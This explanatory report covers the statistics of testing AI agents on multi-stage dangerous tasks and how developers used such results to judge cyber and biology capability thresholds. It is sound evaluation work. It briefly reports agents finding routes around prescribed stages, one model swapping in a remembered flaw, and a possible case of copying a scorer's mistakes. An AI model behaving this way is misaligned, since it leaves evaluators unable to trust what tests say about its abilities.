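If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any four of the B attempts. There are B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3) ÷ 24 ways to choose them, and this number replaces B − 3 in the formula. For 20 attempts, there are 17 ways to finish under full reset and 4,845 under full retention.

A single save point divides the chain into two stretches, and the agent needs an unbroken series of successes in each. This gives (B − 2)(B − 3) ÷ 2 ways to finish, or 153 for 20 attempts. In general, for k stages divided into a stretches, the count is the number of ways to choose a items from B − k + a.

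### Forty failures and a 1% target

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the "Implement paper" record. They ask how long a campaign could be if its risk must stay at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. That confidence level means that if the true risk were above 1%, the chance of a record with no successes would be less than 2.5%.

If the agent has the same chance p of passing at every stage, it fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. That falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so higher values are implausible. One stage could have a higher chance if the others had lower ones, but the product of the four is greatest when they are equal. The highest plausible chance of passing all four stages in a row is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In 169 attempts, such a run could end at any of 166 points, so the highest plausible chance of at least one run is 166 times as large, or just under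 1%.

The next table gives the longest campaign that meets the target under each reset rule. The row for a single save point comes from applying the formula to the same record.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered by the counting formula | Attempts covered by a more exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | 185 |
| Progress since a single save point | 20 | – |
| Nothing but the attempt | 9 | 10 |

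The formula is slightly too cautious because, under full reset, an unbroken series can begin only where a new run begins, and some runs use up several attempts before failing. The researchers got the more exact figure of 185 by using a computer to divide all the plausible combinations of chances of passing each stage into about 1.3 million regions and put an upper limit on the risk in each. At 186 attempts, an agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each stage already has a risk slightly above 1%.

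If that agent keeps its progress, its chance of finishing is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven, and over 99.9% in 169. So the 40 failures support a reassuring claim about 169 attempts if the agent loses its progress after each one, but they can't rule out near-certain success if it keeps its progress.

More tests help far more under full reset.

| Failed tests at each of four stages | Attempts covered under full reset | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
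|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failed tests roughly halves the highest plausible chance of success at each stage. The chance of four successes in a row then falls by a factor of nearly 16, so the campaign can be much longer under full reset. If progress is kept, the agent needs about twice as many attempts per stage, so the campaign can only be about twice as long. To keep the risk at or below one in 10,000 over a campaign of a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and 16 million if progress is kept.

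### How to divide the tests among the stages

In this example, running the same number of tests at each stage is a good choice. If the evaluators had run 25 of their 40 tests at one stage and five at each of the others, the full-reset formula would cover only 60 attempts. If they had skipped one stage and divided the tests among the other three, it would cover only 17 attempts, because the agent might always pass the stage they skipped.

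Save points can make some stages hardly worth testing. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each stage, and a save point separates a single stage from a stretch of three. The single stage takes about 100 attempts on average, and the stretch of three takes about a million. In 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single stage but has only about a 1% chance of passing the stretch of three. Only very strong evidence that the single stage is hard would change the overall risk.

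Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a general version of this for long campaigns and small risks. The most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the stages in stretches that the agent is still unlikely to pass. In an intermediate case, where the single stage takes half the campaign's budget on average, that stage should get about half as many tests as each stage in the long stretch.

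Similar plans exist in reliability engineering. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) divides 20,000 tests among five components of a safety system. The component that can disable the system on its own gets 8,000 tests, three others get 4,000 each, and the fifth gets none. The fifth can disable the system only if two other components, which already have 8,000 tests between them, fail at the same time.

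Evaluators have to set the numbers of tests in advance, and they can't use this method if even one test succeeds. A developer might then be tempted to retrain the model and start a new record. Engineers of safety-critical software face the same temptation after they fix a fault. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the same reasoning, developers should not discard the earlier success just because they have retrained the model.

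### When only one stage blocks the agent

The figure of 169 attempts depends on failures at all four stages. If an agent passes three stages easily and always fails the fourth, its record is much weaker evidence of safety, because only the fourth stage has a small chance of success and the other three barely reduce the chance of completing the whole task.

The campaign risk is then close to the chance of passing the blocking stage at least once in c tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ. To show with 97.5% confidence that this is at most 1%, evaluators need about 367 failed tests for every try the campaign allows, or 3,670 for ten tries. After 100 failed tests, the chance per try could still be 3.6%, so even a single try could exceed the target. The reset rule makes little difference here, because an agent that is good at the other stages soon gets back to the blocking one.

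### Agents that save their progress

Developers already build systems that keep an agent's progress. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company, describes one that collects training examples of agents using ordinary desktop software. For a task that agents can't finish in one attempt, another model divides the work into milestones and writes a check for each. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves a copy of the computer's workspace together with the agent's record of what it has done, what it has learned and what remains. Later attempts start from that copy, which remains available even if they fail.

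In one case, agents had to build a model of a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender. Some attempts failed early because the roof ring missed its supporting posts. Later attempts started from a saved scene with a sound frame. Some put the solar cells in the wrong place, while others added the equipment correctly. One finishing attempt left the glass opaque, which hid the interior, but two others from the same saved scene passed every check. None of the finishing attempts had to rebuild the frame.

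This is very close to full retention. The system can also keep useful states from failed attempts, which the model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues doesn't allow for. An agent that starts with a stage half done may be more likely to pass it than it was in tests that started at the beginning of the stage.

An attacker can't save and restore a victim's network in this way, but can save the agent's notes, the stolen passwords and a map of the machines. Any access the defenders haven't closed also survives. It is safer to assume that the agent keeps its progress unless evaluators can identify something that forces it to start again, such as defenders who reliably detect failed attempts. Under that assumption, the "Implement paper" record would cover ten attempts, which an automated system could make very quickly.

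### Harder test conditions and other routes

The bound holds only if the agent's chance of passing its next stage never exceeds its chance of passing that stage from the prepared checkpoint, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The agent may change its plans or take advice from a person, as long as this doesn't raise its chance above that limit. The tests alone can't show whether this condition is met.

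The prepared states must therefore be no harder than the ones the agent faces in real use. Coding agents usually did better when they started from correct code than from their own edits, which suggests that prepared tests would overestimate an agent's ability rather than underestimate it. But an agent that starts partway through lacks what it would have learned in the earlier stages, so it may fail a stage that it could pass in a real campaign.

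Learning between attempts can break the condition too. NorthCUA turns earlier attempts into written guidance. In one task, an agent built a sales dashboard, but its charts kept the default colours and failed the final check. The system added the right colour and chart settings to its guidance, and a new attempt from the original files passed all 26 checks. If guidance like this doubled the highest plausible chance at every stage, the chance of four successes in a row would be 16 times higher. The full-reset formula would then cover 13 attempts instead of 169.

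Faulty scoring has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made it feasible to run very large numbers of software tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the checks now matter more. In the four-stage example, if the checks missed 30% of real successes, the upper limit on the true chance of success at each stage would rise from 8.8% to 12.6%. The full-reset formula would then cover 42 attempts.

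The agent must also have no other way to reach the goal, because forty failures along one route don't set an upper bound on its chance of succeeding by another. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, agents found routes around the prescribed stages.

### A hidden cause shared by every stage

The most serious danger is that success at one stage may be correlated with success at the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two stages and two attempts, in which the agent keeps all its progress between attempts. Suppose an administrator has used the same default password everywhere on 5% of networks. The agent passes every stage on those networks and fails every stage on the others.

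If testers use a newly chosen network for each test, they measure a 5% success rate at each stage. Treating the stages as independent gives a 0.05² = 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts. The measured averages are correct, but an agent that passes stage one is certain to pass stage two, so the true chance of passing both is 5%, or 20 times higher.

Engineers call the equivalent problem in machines common-cause failure. A plant with several backup pumps may be safe unless they all fail, but a single flood could disable every one. In a dangerous chain, harm occurs when the agent passes every stage, so the same mathematics applies with stage successes in place of pump failures.

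Engineers calculating reliability often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures also affects the others. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives typical values of 1% to 30% for this share. Suppose that a shared cause accounts for 1% of an agent's successes at each stage, and that the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each stage. Its chance of passing all four is then about 0.09%, some 15 times the 0.006% estimated if the stages are independent. With a 10% share, the chance is about 0.9%, so a single run would use up nearly all of the 1% allowance.

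Programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss safety systems that use several programs written by different teams. Experiments showed that this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The teams sometimes made similar mistakes. Even when they didn't, some inputs were harder than others, so when one program failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it too. Networks probably vary in the same way, since a company careless enough to let an agent through one stage may well be careless at the next.

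Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 method avoids the assumption of independence altogether. It gives an upper bound on the chance that a system fails when called on, after tests of its components with no failures:

upper bound = ln(1/α) ÷ N

Here α is 2.5% for 97.5% confidence. N is the number of tests on the components that would have to fail together to disable the system. If there are several such groups of components, N is the number for the group with the fewest tests.

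An agent completes the chain only if it passes all four stages, so all 40 tests count, and the bound is ln(40) ÷ 40 = 9.2%. The 40 stage tests are therefore no stronger evidence than 40 failed runs of the whole chain. Even for one run, meeting the 1% target would take 369 failed tests.

The test results are the same in both cases, so the gap between 9.2% and 0.006% comes entirely from the assumption about how the stages are related. This assumption matters even more in longer chains. With ten failures at each of six stages, the full-reset formula of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues covers 222,455 attempts. Without their cap on the agent's chances after earlier successes, the same 60 tests can't rule out a chance of success as high as 6% in a single run.

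Littlewood and Strigini show that a perfect record proves little without such an assumption. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A claim that goes far beyond the test needs strong support from another source.

Nuclear engineers have used direct tests successfully by running many of them under favourable conditions. Before the Sizewell B power station in Britain opened, testers put the final version of its reactor protection software through 5,000 simulated emergencies. The results supported a claim, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. The method assumes that the tests match the emergencies expected in operation, that each test is independent and that the testers can recognize every failure.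 A protection system nearly meets these conditions, because it returns to the same initial state after each shutdown and the correct response is nearly always to shut the reactor down. An agent that remembers earlier attempts is much harder to test in this way.

Testers can reduce the risk from shared causes by using many separately built networks. But if the agent never succeeds, even varied tests can't show whether one success makes the next more likely.

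## What if a person or another tool does the stage the agent fails?

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's failures shows only how the agent performs alone. An attacker whose agent keeps getting stuck at one stage can do that stage by hand, buy the result from someone else or give the stage to a different model. In a hacking test reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model built on progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money.

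### Supplying one stage of four

Supplying a stage replaces its pass rate with 1, as long as the help always works and the agent can carry on from it. If someone supplies stage two for the four-stage agent, its success rate rises from 13% to

0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or 65%

Help with any other stage makes little difference.

| Stage supplied | Calculation | Success on the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
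| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 13.0% |
| One | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 14.4% |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 64.8% |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 16.2% |
| Four | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 14.4% |
| One, three and four | 0.2 | 20.0% |

When a person or another tool completes a stage for the agent, the end-to-end success rate is divided by the agent's pass rate on that stage. This multiplies the success rate by 5 if the agent passes the stage 20% of the time, but by only about 1.1 if it passes 90% of the time.

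The agent that passes each stage 60% of the time also finishes 13% of its runs alone, but doing one stage for it raises that only to 22%. The two agents finish about equally often alone, but with help at the right stage, one succeeds about three times as often as the other. An agent that could never pass stage two would score zero alone and still reach 65% with help at that stage.

The helper may fail too. If it completes stage two 60% of the time, the overall rate is 0.648 × 0.6 = 39%. The agent may also do better or worse with the helper's work than with its own. A prepared checkpoint after stage two is a good test of this, because the agent would also start from someone else's work in actual use. A person can also help in smaller ways, such as choosing among the model's suggestions, as in expert best-of-N.

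### Network access as a supplied stage

In AISI's ranges, the evaluators start the agent inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. UK AISI and CAISI state this condition when they conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when "given initial network access".

When a range starts the model inside the network, the success rate measures how often the model finishes the attack once it has access. A model that finished 60% of these runs but could break in by itself only 10% of the time would complete the whole attack about 6% of the time. For an attacker who already has a working password, the relevant figure is 60%.

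Such attackers are common enough for risk researchers to model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes a type of data theft that starts with purchased login details. The ranges also leave out active defenders, and attackers can't usually buy their absence.

### Finding the stage that limits attackers

Bottleneck analysis compares the cost or difficulty of each stage with and without AI to determine whether AI eases the stage that limits attackers. The answer depends on the attacker. In the next table, two people each use the four-stage agent, and either the person or the agent does each stage, whichever is better at it.

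| Who does the work | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Ann with the agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 58% |
| Ben alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Ben with the agent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15% |

Ben is the better attacker without AI, but Ann gains far more from the agent because it does her weakest stage well. Ben and the agent are both bad at stage two.

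*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack. To find out which phases cost most without AI, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks since 2010. They converted the days to money at $500,000 a year and called any phase that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost a bottleneck.

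| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run it | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 3 | 6% |
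| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

If AI made weaponization free in an attack with these average cost shares, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 attacks instead of one. Free installation would save only 3%. Removing even the most expensive phase has a smaller effect here than the fivefold gain from completing the blocking stage for the four-stage agent, because costs add across phases while success rates multiply.

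The averages come from only 13 attacks, so a single attack can change them a lot. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts also estimated the cost for a skilled professional who already knew what the attackers had done. A beginner might be unable to do some phases, however much they spent.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and 6% of the time at exploiting weaknesses. They proposed measuring how much time and effort AI saves in each phase, but they reported no such measurements, only success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings.

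### Putting a probability on each stage

Murray, who works at the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues from several institutions go further and estimate the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one,

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The attack fails if any step in the model fails, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics.

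The researchers took their figures for a world without AI from case studies and from reports by security companies, government agencies, police and the press. An expert then reviewed each model. The data are limited because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

The figures for a world with AI are judgements. Nine cybersecurity experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. The design called for 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed one another's answers and estimated again.

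For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

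The models estimated a higher risk with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimated a lower risk in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumption about which stage most affects a result.

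They also show where a supplied stage belongs in the calculation. When an attack can't begin without a step such as reconnaissance, the researchers sometimes set that step's success rate to 100% and count failures there as fewer attempts. Similarly, buying a password raises an attempt's chance of success but limits attempts to people who can get a password.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

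By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run that summer, to find out whether such knowledge would help beginners do practical work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 the internet alone.

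The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, here called A, B and C. Some of the percentages below come from the differences and ratios in the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary skills | 78% | 82% |
| Core task A | 55% | 69% |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% |
| Core task C | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

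The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks but slightly worse on the whole workflow. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without the models and four with them, so the models could have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters. If the models had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

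The results for partial progress were clearer. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models than of the other group got that far. The exception was completing core task B, for which the models often gave participants wrong information. Participants with language models asked for materials sooner than the others, but they didn't ask for the right ones any sooner.

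We can use the same results to estimate how many participants would have completed the core tasks if someone had supplied B. Participants had to succeed at A before trying C, but they didn't need their own results from B because the organisers provided the main materials for C. Nine people in the internet group and 14 in the group with language models completed C, so they had done all the core work except perhaps B. With B supplied, the completion rates would have been 12% and 18% instead of 6.6% and 5.2%. The difference between the groups could still be due to chance, but the models' possible benefit appears only when B is supplied.

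The trial didn't test this kind of help. The organisers blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them. They also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to set one up or obtain materials. The result applies to a novice who has a laboratory and a mid-2025 model but no skilled person to help.

Results like these can quickly go out of date. In an earlier study at RAND, an American research institute, people had eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave no statistically significant benefit, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running on two of Anthropic's 2026 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

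With a chatbot, participants had to carry out the attack themselves, but with the agent they only had to give simple instructions and deal with processes that got stuck. The models were also newer, so the comparison can't show how much the change in the participants' role mattered. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the physical work unless machines can do it.

### When skilled help is scarce

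A supplied stage can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. The 65% for the four-stage agent applies only to attackers who can get stage two done, and most attackers may lack that skill. Suppose 1,000 people each use the agent for one attack, and ten of them can find help with stage two. If nobody had help, about 130 attacks would succeed. Helping those ten adds only about five more successes. If the agent could never pass stage two alone, only the ten attackers with help could succeed, and about six or seven of them would.

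Someone who can do the hardest stage may not need the agent. An expert who passes every stage 90% of the time would complete the whole chain alone in 0.9⁴ = 66% of attempts. If the expert did only stage two and left the rest to the agent, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 58%. Attributing that 58% to the AI would be wrong, since the expert does slightly better alone.

The agent would still save the expert a great deal of time. If the stages take equally long, an expert who does only one of them can take part in nearly four times as many attacks and succeed in more than three times as many. A shortage of experts therefore limits the danger less when AI can do the routine work.

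The price of a stage gives some idea of how many attackers could obtain it. In the estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues collected, the average cost without AI was about $8,000 for installation and about $207,000 for weaponization, so far more people could pay for installation. But one person can make a malicious program and sell it to many others, so buying it may cost much less than making it.

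## How do developers and governments use chain results to judge capability thresholds?

An agent that needs help at one stage can be below one capability threshold and above another, because some thresholds describe a model that completes a dangerous task alone and others describe a model that helps a person do it. Complete unaided runs are direct evidence of autonomy, but they are little evidence of what a beginner could achieve with the model's help.

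### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes their definitions, under which a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical one could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

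OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives two ways to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a stated goal. Both describe complete chains, so a model that completes most of the steps but not all does not qualify.

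In OpenAI's other categories, biology and AI research, a model could reach the High level without ever finishing a chain alone. The High level in biology concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and the Critical level concerns an expert working on a new one. In AI research, a model reaches the High level if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good mid-career engineer assigned to them would.

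In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" as a warning before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that they trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. According to Google DeepMind (2025), early-warning tests feed into a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

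Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is built around published risk reports with outside review, and the old safety levels appear only in an appendix.

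The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their legal duties in the EU. Under the code, developers define their own risk tiers but must add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

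| What the threshold describes | Example | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes the task alone | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Complete unaided runs |
| The model helps a person | OpenAI's High level for biology | Trials of people with and without the model |
| The model is approaching a dangerous level | Google's tracked levels | Progress on separate stages and easier chains |

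### Three decisions in one summer

Developers judging a capability threshold can rule the capability out, rule it in, or warn that it may be near. OpenAI made all three kinds of decision about cybersecurity within a month in 2026.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra | Can't rule out Critical |
| About 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, but not Critical |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical |

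The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), warned that early test results and expert opinion had left the company unable to show that Astra was below the threshold. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra was above it. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for outside testing.

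Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) presented a warning as a finding. It reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", but OpenAI didn't conclude that until September.

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an older model for security professionals, before launch. OpenAI ruled out the Critical threshold and placed the model below it, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. That conclusion needs much more support than a warning does, because OpenAI then released the model without the safeguards that Critical requires.

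### The evidence that put Astra over the line

OpenAI announced the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). The strongest evidence came from two long tests on real software, in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the target's source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants.

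In one test, Astra had to break into a widely used browser through previously unreported flaws. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the final attack, opening a web page was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer, outside the browser's protective sandbox. In the second test, Astra combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

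OpenAI gave no success rate for these tests, but a single genuine success is enough to show that Astra could complete such a chain. However, the threshold refers to "many" systems, and two successes can't establish how many others Astra could compromise. OpenAI therefore had to combine these successes with results from other tests, and wrote that its investigation "all together" supported the Critical rating.

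Those other tests used several measures, and the company Irregular ran two of them.

| Test | What counts as success | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Solving one of 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Solving one of 10 long attack scenarios at least once | 9 | 6 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Average success rate | 59% | 27% |
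| SRE-Bench | Meeting all six goals on a program within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking one of 22 pieces of software | 10 | 1 |

Of these, CyScenarioBench is the most similar to the long chains in earlier examples. Sol solved six scenarios at least once, and Astra solved nine. If each scenario counts equally, Sol's average success rate was 45% on its six and Astra's was 66% on its nine. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and was more reliable on the ones it could solve. Counting the scenarios solved at least once shows only the first improvement.

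Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the partial-credit test of browser exploits. OpenAI gave it five attempts at each flaw and combined the steps it completed across all five, so one full exploit in any attempt earned full marks. A model with a 40% chance of a full exploit per attempt would get full marks on 92% of the tasks (1 − 0.6⁵), so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeds on every attempt.

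OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw in the same software and used that instead. ExploitBench counted this as a success. ExploitGym, a set of 869 similar challenges, would have counted it as a failure, because it requires exploits to use the intended flaw and gives no credit for partial progress. ExploitGym's rule is better for measuring a particular skill, but ExploitBench's makes more sense for judging danger, as long as the substitute flaw would also exist in a real target. OpenAI dealt with the memory problem by building a new version from 20 recent flaws, on which Astra still far outperformed Sol.

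Irregular's conclusion was more cautious than OpenAI's. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. But seven failures are weak evidence of inability. Even if those challenges were a random sample of similar targets, the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate would be 35%.

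The two conclusions may also rest on different test conditions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it work for more than a day, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The companies may define "hardened" differently. If OpenAI's two successes were genuine, Irregular's failures show only that Astra didn't succeed against those targets under those conditions.

### Tests that inform a judgement without deciding it

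At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on whether a model has reached a capability threshold and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. No single score automatically puts a model over a threshold. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework includes almost nothing about the evaluations behind the thresholds, so outsiders have to look for them in the system cards.

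For some tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which a model may have reached the level. In one test, a model designs DNA sequences that a particular protein will bind to, and a second computer model scores them against sequences from a free design program. After surveying 20 outside experts, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at winning 90% of the comparisons. Astra won 11%. OpenAI now doubts the test, because a high score might only mean that Astra had learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes.

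Astra came much closer to the indicative threshold for High on a test of AI research, in which it had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments. Each bug had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below the threshold. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The earlier conclusion may well have been correct when OpenAI made it, but it was out of date by the next release.

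OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that informed the Critical cybersecurity rating separately from "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated chain from the card's biology chapter, made by the firm Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage check of its first results. OpenAI labelled this test exploratory. A realistic chain can therefore have little formal weight, especially if nobody has worked out what score would be dangerous.

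The conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview closely followed the test conditions. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the results, testers found that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, no active defenders and little monitoring, but couldn't find new exploits in a well-configured, fully updated sandbox.

Governments have mainly used chain results to warn defenders. When AISI published its Zero Energy results in December 2026, OpenAI had already rated both of the successful models Critical. The results still prompted advice that doesn't depend on where a developer draws its threshold. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

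### The inability argument

A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability usually has to argue that the model can't complete the chain. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires every stage of the chain.
2. The agent can't do at least one of those stages.
3. Nobody else can supply that stage.
4. The tests drew out the agent's full ability.

If all four premises are true, the model can't cause the harm by itself or with help. Each needs its own evidence, and the test results mainly support the second.

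Evaluators' judgment of whether the harm requires every stage depends on how well they understand the possible routes. In ExploitBench, Astra switched to a different flaw, which shows how an agent can get around a stage it has failed. The premise is strongest for a stage that every route must include, such as getting control of the equipment the attacker wants to damage. OpenAI lists three disasters that its cybersecurity safeguards must prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major break-in at international financial systems. An argument about the chain leading to one of these disasters doesn't apply to the other two.

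The claim that an agent can't complete a stage usually rests on repeated failures, which can show only that success is rare. How rare success must be to support the claim depends on how often an attacker can try again and how much progress each failure erases. Evaluators also need to show that the agent reached the stage. In Irregular's short tests, avoiding detection was the weakest of the three skills, with Astra succeeding 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Those success rates are too high to support a claim of inability, even though avoiding detection looks like the stage most likely to hold an attacker back and the score barely changed from one model to the next.

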